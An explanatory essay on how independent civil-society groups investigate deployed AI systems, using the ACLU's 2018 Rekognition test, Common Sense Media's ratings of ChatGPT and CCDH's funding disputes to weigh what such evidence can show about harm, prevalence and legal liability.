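# Civil society investigations as evidence of harm from deployed AI

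## What these investigations are and what they can show

A civil society investigation is an inquiry into an AI system by a non-profit group that is independent of government and also campaigns, litigates or advises on policy. These groups test AI products, count harmful outputs or obtain records of decisions that software has made about people, and then publish their findings. They study deployed systems, which the public, businesses or government bodies already use, rather than models still in the laboratory. Attorneys general, legislators and regulators now cite the results, so it matters what a given result can show.

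People often call this work auditing. Defined broadly, an audit is a systematic check of a system against a stated standard, whoever carries it out. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, a study of what AI policy could borrow from financial, environmental and health auditing, note that by convention oversight by non-profits, journalists and academics does not count as an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, does count it, and lists the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, among the groups that regularly conduct audits with no contractual tie to the company. The broad definition is more useful because it lets independence and quality be checked separately. Even under that definition, some investigations are not audits. For example, a group that obtains a police contract through a public-records request has made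 a finding without checking a system against a standard.

Academic researchers, journalists and regulators also produce similar evidence. Researchers test systems to answer a research question and publish their methods for other specialists to criticise. Journalists test systems for a story, as ProPublica did when it showed that a score for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white ones. Regulators examine systems under legal authority, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. Unlike these three, a civil society group openly wants a particular outcome, and often says so in the same document that gives the results. That is a good reason to check its work closely, but it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

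### Six claims

A report of harm may make any of six claims, which run roughly from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

1. The system can cause the harm. This is a possibility claim, and one documented case proves it, provided the investigators kept the input, the output, the date and the settings. It gives no information about frequency. A failure that turns up once in ten tries and a failure that turns up once in ten million look the same in a single screenshot.

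2. The system causes the harm at some rate under test. The test failure rate is the share of responses judged harmful among the prompts (or photographs, or job applications) that the investigators chose. To establish it they need a fixed set of inputs, a written rule for what counts as harmful, and a count of every result, including the harmless ones. The rate belongs to that set of inputs. Real users may ask for other things, under other settings.

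3. The system causes the harm at some rate in real use. This rate is the prevalence, and measuring it takes a sample of what actual users did and what they got back. The company usually holds those logs. Even a sound figure for prevalence does not pick out anyone who came to harm.

4. The system injured a particular person. Now the evidence concerns one case: what the system put out, who acted on it, and what would have happened otherwise. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, reports two wrongful-arrest suits of this kind that the ACLU filed in 2026, in Maryland and Florida, both over incorrect face matches. Proof that a false match led to an arrest still leaves open whether the software's maker had any warning of the problem.

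5. The company knew. Internal messages, complaint logs and the company's own test results can prove this, and their dates matter as much as their contents. But a company may know of a harm that no law obliges it to prevent.

6. The company broke a law. Somebody has to name the law and bring evidence for each of its elements, and a court or regulator then decides.

The claims are ordered only by how hard they are to support. A person can prove an injury without showing how common it is, and a state can often sue over a deceptive advertisement before it has found any victims. So a report that supports a harder claim does not necessarily support the easier ones.

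### The ACLU's test of Amazon Rekognition

A test that the ACLU ran in 2018 is a good example of how the claims differ, because it was a simple experiment that people debated at length.

Rekognition is an image-analysis service that Amazon sells through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A customer gives it a face, and it searches a database of faces and scores each candidate for similarity out of 100. The customer can set a confidence threshold, and the service discards candidates that score below it. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

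The ACLU's Northern California branch loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into Amazon's Rekognition and searched them for the face of every sitting member of Congress, leaving the match threshold at its default. The software matched 28 members to other people's mugshots, according to *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). Nearly 40% of the false matches involved people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. The test cost $12.33.

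One false match would have been enough to show that such errors are possible. The test's failure rate, 28 members out of 535 or 5.2%, is harder to interpret because it depends on the size of the database. Each search compared one face with 25,000 others, for a total of about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members matched one wrong mugshot, the software erred about once in 480,000 comparisons. A police force using the same software and threshold with ten times as many mugshots should expect a larger share of innocent people to be falsely matched.

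The same arithmetic applies to the racial gap. Nearly 40% of the 28 is eleven people, so the 28 included about 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the rest. If race made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than two tests out of a hundred. The gap is therefore probably real for this software and this database, but eleven people are too few to establish its size.

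Amazon objected to the threshold. The default was 80%, which a spokesperson called acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" and unsuitable for identifying people; the company guided police to use at least 95%, Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported. The recommendation then rose almost at once. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, replying as the AWS manager responsible for machine learning, put it at 99%, and added that police use the results almost exclusively to narrow the field before a human being decides. Amazon also ran a similar search of its own at 99%, against more than 30 times as many faces, and misidentified no member of Congress, as Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported. (An earlier Amazon blog post about a police client had used 85%, according to POGO.)

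The ACLU answered that 80% was the default setting, that Amazon did not ask customers what they were using the service for, and that Amazon's website showed an 80% score in an example of verifying users by their faces. It added that an independent expert had verified the test.

Both sets of results can be right, because they describe the same product at two settings. Together they suggest that the setting matters a great deal. The underlying dispute was about which threshold police commonly use and what they usually do with a match. The experiments could not settle this because they did not involve police.

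Early in 2019, a Gizmodo reporter asked the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, whether it followed Amazon's advice on confidence thresholds. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson replied (*Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined by Its Only Known Police Client*). According to POGO, the office's system returned the five closest faces however low they scored. This badly weakens Amazon's objection that the ACLU's test was unrealistic, because the only police client Amazon had acknowledged did not use the recommended setting.

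The 5.2% is still not an error rate for Oregon policing. On a list of five candidates, at least four are normally wrong by design, so whether anyone is harmed depends almost entirely on what detectives do next, not on the number of false matches. The sheriff's office said its policy forbade enforcement action based only on a lead from the software. A slide from the office's presentation, which the ACLU had obtained through a records request, showed a correct identification that scored 96.03%, which Amazon's recommended threshold would have excluded. Gizmodo found no evidence that the office had abused the system. AWS said there had never been a complaint from the public, but that is limited reassurance, because a person who becomes a suspect through a face search may never learn that one was used.

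The test offers much less evidence for the three hardest claims. It injured nobody, and no officer acted on a match. Snow illustrated the danger with a San Francisco case in which police held an elderly Black woman at gunpoint after a number-plate reader wrongly flagged her car as stolen. That case is fair evidence of how police may treat a machine's mistake, but it is not evidence about Rekognition. Amazon's public replies prove that it knew of the finding from July 2018, but not what it knew when it chose the default. Snow did not accuse Amazon of any offence in the report, but asked Congress to pass a new law imposing a moratorium.

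The same limits apply when a system passes a test. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, later advertised itself as "100% accurate" under the ACLU's methodology. Raji and colleagues cite this as an example of using a good score to hide a different problem, since the lawsuits against Clearview were about how it collected photographs of faces.

The ACLU's test of Rekognition plausibly contributed to Amazon's decision to pause police use of the software, but nobody outside Amazon can say how much. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium in June 2020, nearly two years after the test. Fortune (2020) mentioned the ACLU's result alongside pressure from civil rights groups and some of Amazon's investors, and noted that IBM had left the facial recognition business days before. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd were also under way in the United States. When Amazon extended the pause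 in May 2021, it did not say why, the Associated Press reported.

The moratorium is also narrower than the first announcement suggested. The AWS service terms apply it only to police departments' use of the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations, and they exempt searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of those terms and found the words about criminal investigations only in those from 26 June 2020 onward, about two weeks after the announcement. The US Justice Department's 2024 disclosure that the FBI was using Rekognition prompted the comparison. Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, a former employee has since alleged in a British lawsuit that the company sold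 the service to UK police despite the moratorium, which Amazon denies.

Congress has not passed the moratorium that the ACLU asked for. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that members reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would require Congress to explicitly authorise federal biometric systems. One of its sponsors is Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, whom Rekognition had matched to a stranger's mugshot eight years earlier.

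### From paired testers to chatbots

People were sending test cases to gatekeepers to find out how they behave long before this software existed. In paired testing for housing discrimination, two testers approach the same landlord, alike in all relevant respects but different in a characteristic such as ethnicity that should not affect the outcome. If the landlord tells only one of them that the flat is available, that may be discrimination, or the landlord may have let the flat between the two enquiries. Testing many pairs and carefully recording each result can show whether the difference in treatment is a pattern or due to chance.

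*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces the outside testing of algorithms back to these studies. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed several ways of adapting them, including reading a program's code and recording how it treats real or simulated users. The ACLU's test is of this kind, although it had no matched pairs. It relied instead on the investigators already knowing that no member of Congress should match anyone in the database. Recent chatbot tests use human testers again. In these persona tests, researchers pose as a certain kind of user, such as a 13-year-old, and record the replies. Unless they also pose as another kind of user for comparison, they need some other standard for judging the replies, such as the company's published rules.

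A civil society group starts an investigation by choosing a target and finding funding. It then needs access to the system without having its accounts closed or its staff sued. If outsiders can use the product, researchers can pose as users or count the harmful outputs that real users have already made public. If the system is closed to outsiders, as with software that a welfare office runs internally, the group has to work from records, contracts and the people affected. Academics, journalists and regulators also produce findings, but they have different powers and weaknesses. Lawyers use some of the group's findings in court, while legislators and agencies use others to write rules, and all of them have to decide how far to rely on the evidence.

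## Who investigates, who pays and how targets are chosen

Several quite different kinds of group investigate AI products, and a group's usual work has a strong influence on what it looks for.

Campaign groups publish findings to pressure companies and lawmakers. A prominent example is the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which works in Britain and the United States and studied social media before chatbots. Product raters grade products for a particular audience. Common Sense Media, an American organisation best known for its film and game reviews, does this for parents. Consumer groups do similar work for shoppers. The US PIRG Education Fund, for example, has tested AI toys.

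Technical non-profits employ people who can collect and analyse data from online platforms in bulk. In 2023, two of them, AI Forensics in Paris and AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, jointly checked how Microsoft's chatbot answered questions about Swiss and German elections. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, takes reports of child sexual abuse imagery and gets websites to remove it, so much of its evidence about AI comes from images already in circulation. Litigating groups, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Public Citizen in Washington, look for cases to bring. Another, noyb in Vienna, files complaints under European data protection law, including some about false statements that ChatGPT produced about real people.

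Many groups do several of these jobs. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, "We rate, educate, and advocate" (*How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*).

### Budgets and disclosure

These organisations are small compared with the companies they test, but their sizes vary a lot. CCDH's American arm took in $4.25 million in 2024 and spent $3.43 million, according to tax return figures republished by the data site Siviq. Its revenue had grown by 84% in a year. The Chronicle put Common Sense Media at $34 million. In May 2026 Common Sense Media opened a testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, with an annual budget of $20 million (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*).

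In the US, a tax-exempt group files an annual return, Form 990, which gives its income, spending and top salaries, but a public charity can keep its donors' names out of the public copy. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so a reader can often find a charity's donor by searching foundations' grant records. The Washington Free Beacon's *George Soros Gave $250K to British Group Working To Censor Conservative News* used a foundation's grant database in this way to find money that CCDH had not announced.

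Beyond the legal minimum, groups set their own rules on funding and disclosure. Public Citizen refuses money from companies and governments, while the IWF gets most of its income from member companies in the internet industry. EPIC (2026) says in an appeal for donations that individuals fund its work, but the appeal does not list donors. The Youth AI Safety Institute names its main funders on its website and says that it tests products made by some of them, but it does not say how much each one gave.

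### Biased targets and biased findings

A group's interests can bias its choice of what to study. A child-safety group will test whether a chatbot discusses self-harm with a 13-year-old, but will probably not test whether the same chatbot persuades other teenagers to see a doctor. Even if the group's results are accurate, readers may mistake them for an assessment of the whole product, or conclude that the chatbot is worse than others that nobody tested.

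Interests can also bias the finding itself. Investigators may write prompts likely to make the system fail, count borderline replies as harmful, stop as soon as they have a striking example, or leave out harmless results. The published number is then wrong, or is right only for inputs the reader cannot see.

Selective publication can produce a false finding even when every count is accurate. Suppose ten chatbots all give harmful replies to 10% of prompts, and a group puts 100 prompts to each. By chance, the worst of the ten will typically give harmful replies to about 15% of its prompts. If the group publishes only that result, it overstates that chatbot's rate of harmful replies by half and wrongly implies that its rivals are safer.

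Cost and access also affect which systems get investigated. The ACLU's Rekognition test was cheap and needed little more than a customer account. Investigating the software inside a welfare office can take months of records requests, which may produce nothing. The number of critical reports about a system is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it does.

Each source of support creates its own incentives. When donors fund work on a topic, a group that wants its grant renewed has a reason to keep finding the problem serious, so donors seldom need to ask for a particular result. Reporters like a single large percentage and a shocking transcript. A group that needs coverage may rush to test a new product in its first days, when some features don't yet work properly.

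A group that rates AI products and also sponsors a bill on them has reason to define harm as the bill does and to publish before a vote. In 2025 Common Sense Media gave companion chatbots its worst rating while sponsoring a California bill, AB 1064, to keep unsafe ones away from minors, though the rating may well have been right. A group planning a lawsuit needs a clear violation and a sympathetic client, so it looks for the worst case and has little use for a count of harmless ones. It may also hold evidence back until it files.

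Money from a company whose products it tests could lead a group to soften a rating, delay a report or avoid testing a product. It could also lead the group to judge a product harshly to prove its independence.

Other pressures favour accuracy. A company can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact, and its lawyers may then get to read the investigators' notes. Companies also have both the data and the motive to find mistakes. A regulator that relies on one bad report will be slow to trust the next, which matters a great deal to a hotline or a technical group that deals with the same officials every year. Common Sense Media licenses its ratings to distributors and platforms, as it explains in *Partner with us!*, and those ratings would be worth little if parents stopped believing them. (The same arrangement makes some companies its customers.)

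These pressures deter false statements much more than selective ones. A company is unlikely to win a defamation case over a true percentage, no matter how unrepresentative the prompts behind it were.

### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media has been OpenAI's partner, opponent, ally and critic within three years. In January 2024 the two announced a partnership on AI guidelines, educational materials and a selection of family-friendly chatbots for OpenAI's store (Common Sense Media, 2024). KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI opposed California's AB 1064 the following year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, and Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

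OpenAI and Common Sense Media then each prepared a ballot measure for California's voters to decide in November 2026. OpenAI's mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026). On 9 January 2026 they dropped both measures and backed a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

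The merged measure, as Common Sense Media (2026) described it, would have required chatbot companies to:

- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to those under 18
- stop targeting advertising at children, and stop selling or sharing minors' data without a parent's consent
- prevent content that promotes self-harm, eating disorders or violence, as well as simulated romance and emotional dependence
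- give parents controls, and alert them to signs of self-harm
- assess risks every year and undergo independent safety audits, with the state attorney general as enforcer.

OpenAI accepted much here that its own draft had left out. Common Sense Media gave up a ban on phones in schools and a clause letting parents and children sue AI companies, according to a news report that MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reposted. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

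In a letter to legislators published by Common Cause (2026), groups that had worked alongside Common Sense Media argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in California law. They also objected that it defined child protection in terms of "severe harms", which could leave out emotional distress. John Bennett, who leads one of the groups behind the letter, objected that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI. He also pointed out that any later change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature (LAist, *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*).

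A San Francisco Standard investigation, reported in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, found that OpenAI had provided all the funding for the coalition promoting the measure, and that some child-safety groups had lent the coalition their names without knowing this.

The measure never reached the ballot. On 12 February, Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead, but in March EPIC and others were still asking the company to withdraw the text completely. Much of the measure's content survived in SB 1119, a later bill on children's use of chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), describes the bill as an attempt to build on the measure's framework. The June version also let children who suffer actual harm sue for damages, the remedy that the ballot deal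 had given up. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed the bill on 10 September with OpenAI's support. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had joined OpenAI in the talks over its wording, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). The ballot deal differed from companies' routine bargaining over laws that affect them because the other negotiator also rated the company's product.

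Common Sense Media opened its testing institute between the failed measure and the new law. Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, among the funders. It said that the institute keeps complete editorial control and that current employees of funders cannot sit on its advisory board. Hendrix asked Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, about the appearance of a conflict of interest. Reed replied that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what gets published. Outsiders would need to see the grant agreements to confirm this.

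On 7 October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute gave an "unacceptable risk" rating to ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI had launched in August. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute said that several advertised protections had failed its tests, and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether. OpenAI disputed the testing and told the Associated Press that much of it may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

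The table compares the Youth AI Safety Institute's list of funders with Common Sense Media's ratings of the main general-purpose chatbots, which the institute collects on its website.

| Product | Is the maker, or its foundation, a listed funder? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Moderate risk |
| ChatGPT 5 (OpenAI) | Yes | High risk |
| Gemini with teen protections (Google) | No | High risk |
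| Meta AI | No | Unacceptable risk |
| Grok (xAI) | No | Unacceptable risk |
| ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI), October 2026 | Yes | Unacceptable risk |

Without the last row, no two products on the list were rated better than the two funders' products, which could look suspicious. But with only five products, this would happen by chance one time in five. The ratings may also reflect real differences between the products, and most of them came out before Common Sense Media announced the institute's funders.

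The October rating is strong evidence against the simplest suspicion, that a company which gives money gets a good grade. OpenAI's grade got worse after its foundation's support became public, and the institute criticized a product that the company was promoting. The rating is much weaker evidence that money has no influence at all. One harsh rating is little evidence of how the institute treats Anthropic or Pinterest, which products it chooses not to rate, or how Common Sense Media bargains over legislation. The institute also had a reason to be tough, because people had been questioning its independence since it opened.

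Reed told Hendrix that the institute itself would not do advocacy, but that is hard to reconcile with an assessment that calls on a company to stop marketing its product. The institute is also part of an organisation that lobbies for laws on the same products, so its reports are best read as the work of an advocate, whether or not OpenAI funds the institute.

The critics of the ballot deal had interests too. EPIC publishes its own model chatbot bill, and opposed the measure partly because it limited families' ability to sue. The critics' objections to a political bargain are not evidence that Common Sense Media changed a test result.

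### The charge of partisanship against CCDH

CCDH's critics say it is a partisan group that needs alarming results, and some of their evidence is solid. Morgan McSweeney, a Labour Party strategist, helped found it in Britain in 2018. Leaked internal documents listed "kill Musk's Twitter" among its aims. The Free Beacon reports that CCDH does not disclose its donors, that it received $250,000 from George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and that it has lobbied American lawmakers to create a "digital regulator". Alarming results would clearly help CCDH make the case for one.

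Some of the other charges are weaker. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Financial Flim-Flam Backs Imran Ahmed's Center for Countering Digital Hate* links the group's origins to £700,000 in undeclared political donations, but qualifies this with "apparently". The Federalist's *Documents* (2024) repeats an allegation that CCDH misled the US tax authorities to obtain its exemption. The allegation would be serious if true, but it has no bearing on whether a chatbot gave a particular reply. The Soros grant equals about 6% of what CCDH's American arm raised in 2024, too little to suggest that one donor controls it.

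CCDH's critics tend to have a stake of their own, though that doesn't make them wrong. CCDH had campaigned to cut off the advertising income of one critic, The Federalist. Another, Ji, goes through CCDH's tax returns line by line in *Follow the Money*. He discloses there that he is a plaintiff in a related lawsuit, and CCDH had named him in 2021 as one of twelve people spreading most of the anti-vaccine content online.

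The most damaging criticism concerns CCDH's claim in that 2021 report, *The Disinformation Dozen*, that the twelve accounted for up to 73% of anti-vaccine content on Facebook. Facebook replied that they accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content, and that CCDH had drawn its figure from 483 pieces of content in 30 groups. Both figures could be correct, because CCDH counted posts in groups where opponents of vaccination gathered, while Facebook counted views of everything about vaccines, including advice from health authorities. But CCDH presented a figure from its sample as a fact about Facebook as a whole. The same mistake is possible with its chatbot reports, if a failure rate in tests is presented as the rate of failure in ordinary use.

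CCDH responds that it is non-partisan and takes no money from technology companies or governments. Its reports describe their methods so that others can check the work. Its choice of targets gives some support to its claim to be non-partisan. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was a Democrat when CCDH named him among the twelve, and it has since criticised OpenAI as well as Elon Musk's companies.

That answer doesn't remove the concern about selection, because a group can refuse corporate money and still have strong views about which companies deserve attention. It is reasonable to trust CCDH's saved transcripts more than its headline percentages, and those percentages more than any impression that the companies it has tested are the worst.

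### Checks a reader can run

A reader can check a report for these biases without repeating the research, starting with its funding. A useful disclosure gives names, amounts and dates, and appears in the report itself. The institute's October assessment includes a general statement about industry funding, which is better than most, but without amounts readers can't tell whether the institute could afford to lose OpenAI's support. If a group names no donors, foundation grant databases often list some of them.

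It also matters whether the group had a rule for choosing which product to test. The Youth AI Safety Institute says that it tests "the most used AI products". ChatGPT qualifies, since 40% of all 9- to 17-year-olds in the institute's own survey mentioned using it. If a report gives no rule, readers need to know how many other products the group tried and what happened to those results.

A group that only wanted headlines would leave out favourable results, so including them is a good sign. The institute reported that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play with teenagers. It also found that the chatbot generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Readers can also check a group's older reports to see whether any product has ever passed.

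The last check is whether the investigators fixed their protocol (the prompts, coding rules and pass mark) before they saw the results. A group can prove the protocol's date by lodging a copy with a public registry. The institute ran its full set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, before OpenAI launched the teen version, and then ran the same prompts again. It could not have written them to exploit weaknesses in a product that did not yet exist. On launch day, two of the institute's experts, Torney and Radesky, published a list of open questions, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, and welcomed the general approach in it. A group that picks its pass mark after seeing the scores can make almost any product fail. The institute required 95% on its most severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of the five.

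## Getting access and staying within the law

Once a group has chosen a product and fixed its protocol, it still has to get access to the system. The kind of access it uses limits which of the six claims it can support. Deeper access generally supports claims that are harder to establish, but it also brings more legal conditions and makes the group more dependent on the company.

### Five levels of access

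Most chatbot investigations start with an ordinary account. The tester sees what a customer sees, including the effect of any safety filter, so a saved reply is good evidence that the product as sold can give such a reply. But the tester can't see how the reply was produced. A company usually places its own instructions (the system prompt) ahead of the user's message and runs filters over both the message and the answer. It may adjust all of this to the user's age, country or history, and it can change the model without telling anyone. If a chatbot refuses a request on Monday and complies on Thursday, the tester often can't tell whether the company changed something or the chatbot's answers normally vary that much. Repeating each prompt on several accounts and recording the time, the subscription and every visible setting partly solves this problem.

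Typing prompts by hand also keeps samples small. If a tester tries 30 prompts and gets no harmful reply, the true failure rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 prompts with no harmful reply, that upper limit falls to about 0.1%.

Samples of that size usually require an application programming interface (API), through which developers send requests to a model from their own software. An API often lets the tester choose a model version and control how random its answers are, which makes a result easier to repeat. But it may leave out the consumer app's system prompt, age protections and memory of earlier conversations, so a failure rate measured through an API could be higher or lower than the rate in the app. The ACLU didn't have this problem with Rekognition, because Amazon sold the service to developers and had no separate consumer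 version.

With an account or an API, a tester can only send inputs and observe outputs. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues argue in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024) that auditors also need access to models and data for effective outside oversight. Auditors do need that access to explain a failure or rule one out, but a group can show that a failure happens without it.

Some AI systems publish their outputs. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, does this when users tag it on X. Investigators can scrape such posts, meaning collect them with a program, or get them from a firm that has already done so. Because real users asked for these outputs, they can support claims about how common a harm is, at least in public use. The New York Times used totals from the analytics company Tweet Binder when it counted the images Grok posted around New Year 2026 (Conger, Freedman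 and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

A count of public posts misses private use. X restricted what Grok would post publicly that January, but Conger and colleagues noted that people could still make sexual images in private on Grok's app and website. A fall in the public count might therefore mean that Grok was making fewer such images, or that users had moved to private use. The count also misses requests that a filter blocked and anything deleted before the collection began.

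The next level is data that a company must supply by law. European data protection law entitles people to copies of their own records, so a group can ask volunteers to request theirs and then pool them. However, volunteers are rarely typical users. Researchers can also request platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), discussed below.

What the company hands over may be less than it holds, and this can distort the findings. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, simulated audits that check whether a system disadvantages a group of people, such as non-white defendants seeking parole. They varied what the auditor could see:

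- Group totals with a little random noise added to protect privacy still gave accurate measures of unfairness, but auditors couldn't use them to find out why the gap existed.
- Incomplete individual records tended to make gaps look smaller than they were.
- Synthetic records, which software generates to resemble the real ones, also tended to hide gaps.

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that a worrying disparity should be taken seriously even when the data behind it are imperfect. Their conclusion is a useful answer to companies that dismiss a finding because the auditor lacked full data. But it applies to gaps between groups and does not support a chatbot failure rate based on badly chosen prompts.

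Internal records are the deepest level of access. They include usage logs, user numbers, complaints, safety tests and staff messages. They are the best evidence of how common a harm is and nearly the only evidence of what a company knew. Groups seldom get them by asking the company. Whistleblowers leak them, companies hand them over in lawsuits, regulators use legal powers to demand them, and public bodies release some in response to records requests. A leak may contain only the most damaging documents, and a court may bar the parties from publishing what they receive.

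### Contracts, computer misuse and privacy

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, which often forbid things that testers need to do, such as collecting data automatically, registering with false details and trying to get round safety measures. These rules are sensible because a prompt that checks a filter looks exactly like one meant to defeat it, and large-scale scraping costs companies money and can expose users' data.

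Companies usually respond to a breach of their terms of service by closing the investigator's account, which they can do without going to court. Losing the account can end a test halfway and prevent anyone from repeating it. Lawsuits for breach of contract are much rarer but far more expensive to defend.

The main American computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed adapting paired testing to algorithms, and other researchers feared that creating fake accounts to test for discrimination would break this law, so they challenged it with the ACLU's help. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington held that merely breaking a public website's terms, as they planned to do, did not violate the Act.

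Two years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ that scraping public pages probably does not violate the Act either. But a lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. American testers who stay on public pages are therefore more likely to face a contract claim than prosecution. Using somebody else's login or getting past a password is riskier. American rulings also don't protect anyone under other countries' laws, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990.

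Privacy law protects the people whose posts an investigator collects. Scraped posts contain names and faces, and sometimes details of health or sex lives, which European law protects most strictly. A group needs a lawful reason to hold such data, and has to limit what it collects and keep the data secure.

Companies also cite privacy when they object to research. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram that used data volunteers had donated from their own feeds. Facebook had complained that the project broke its terms and collected data on people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action, but Facebook denied that it had intended to sue. Facebook had a point about privacy, since a person's feed contains other people's posts. But Zaccour and colleagues argue that privacy and access are compatible. For example, researchers can analyze data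 inside a secure system without removing it.

### X Corp. v. CCDH

X Corp. sued CCDH in July 2023, nine months after Musk bought the company, then called Twitter. CCDH had published reports that hate speech was spreading on the platform under its new owner. X accused CCDH of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers (Kolodny, CNBC, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*) and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

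X alleged that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping posts and had violated the CFAA. It also alleged that CCDH had interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch, a social media analytics firm, by using a login supplied by another non-profit, the European Climate Foundation. The breach-of-contract claim had a real basis. According to the court's ruling, as published by FindLaw, CCDH opened an account in 2019 under terms that expressly prohibited scraping without consent, though they didn't define "scraping".

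Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a court dismiss a suit over speech on a public issue early unless the claimant shows that it will probably win. (A SLAPP is a "strategic lawsuit against public participation".) X had framed its case as one about data. Goldman (2024), in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, explains that this failed because the only support for X's claim of harm came from its allegations about what CCDH published.

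The individual claims then failed largely for lack of the right kind of loss. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that X had not convincingly shown significant losses from CCDH's conduct under either the contract or the CFAA. EFF was one of four civil liberties organisations that backed CCDH before Breyer and then on appeal, where they filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024). They argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover money for reputational damage, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

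X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, saying that Breyer had converted "vanilla breach of contract" claims into a defamation claim that X never made, as quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). This argument has some force, because a party that breaks a contract often has to pay for the economic loss that follows, and lost advertising is an economic loss. But X would have difficulty showing that the breach caused the loss. Any advertisers who left did so because of what CCDH reported, and would presumably have left even if CCDH had copied the same posts by hand.

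The appeal was still pending in January 2026. At a hearing that autumn, one judge questioned X's theory of contract damages and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Even a win for CCDH would give researchers limited protection. Breyer did not hold that people may scrape X, or that a ban on scraping is void. A company with a different kind of loss, such as the cost of overloaded servers, would have a better case. X has also rewritten its terms. The November 2024 version set damages in advance, at $15,000 per million posts, for anyone who collects more than a million in a day without permission, and sent disputes to courts in Texas. If a court enforced that clause, X would no longer need to prove its loss. But most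 investigations stay far below the limit, and CCDH's 2026 sample of Grok images, for example, contained 20,000.

A lawsuit can also harm a group that wins in court. X has sued Media Matters, an American media watchdog, in several countries. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the litigation, and in December 2025 an appeals court lifted an order that had blocked the foreign cases, Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reported. Legal costs on that scale could equal a full year's spending at CCDH's American arm.

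### Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

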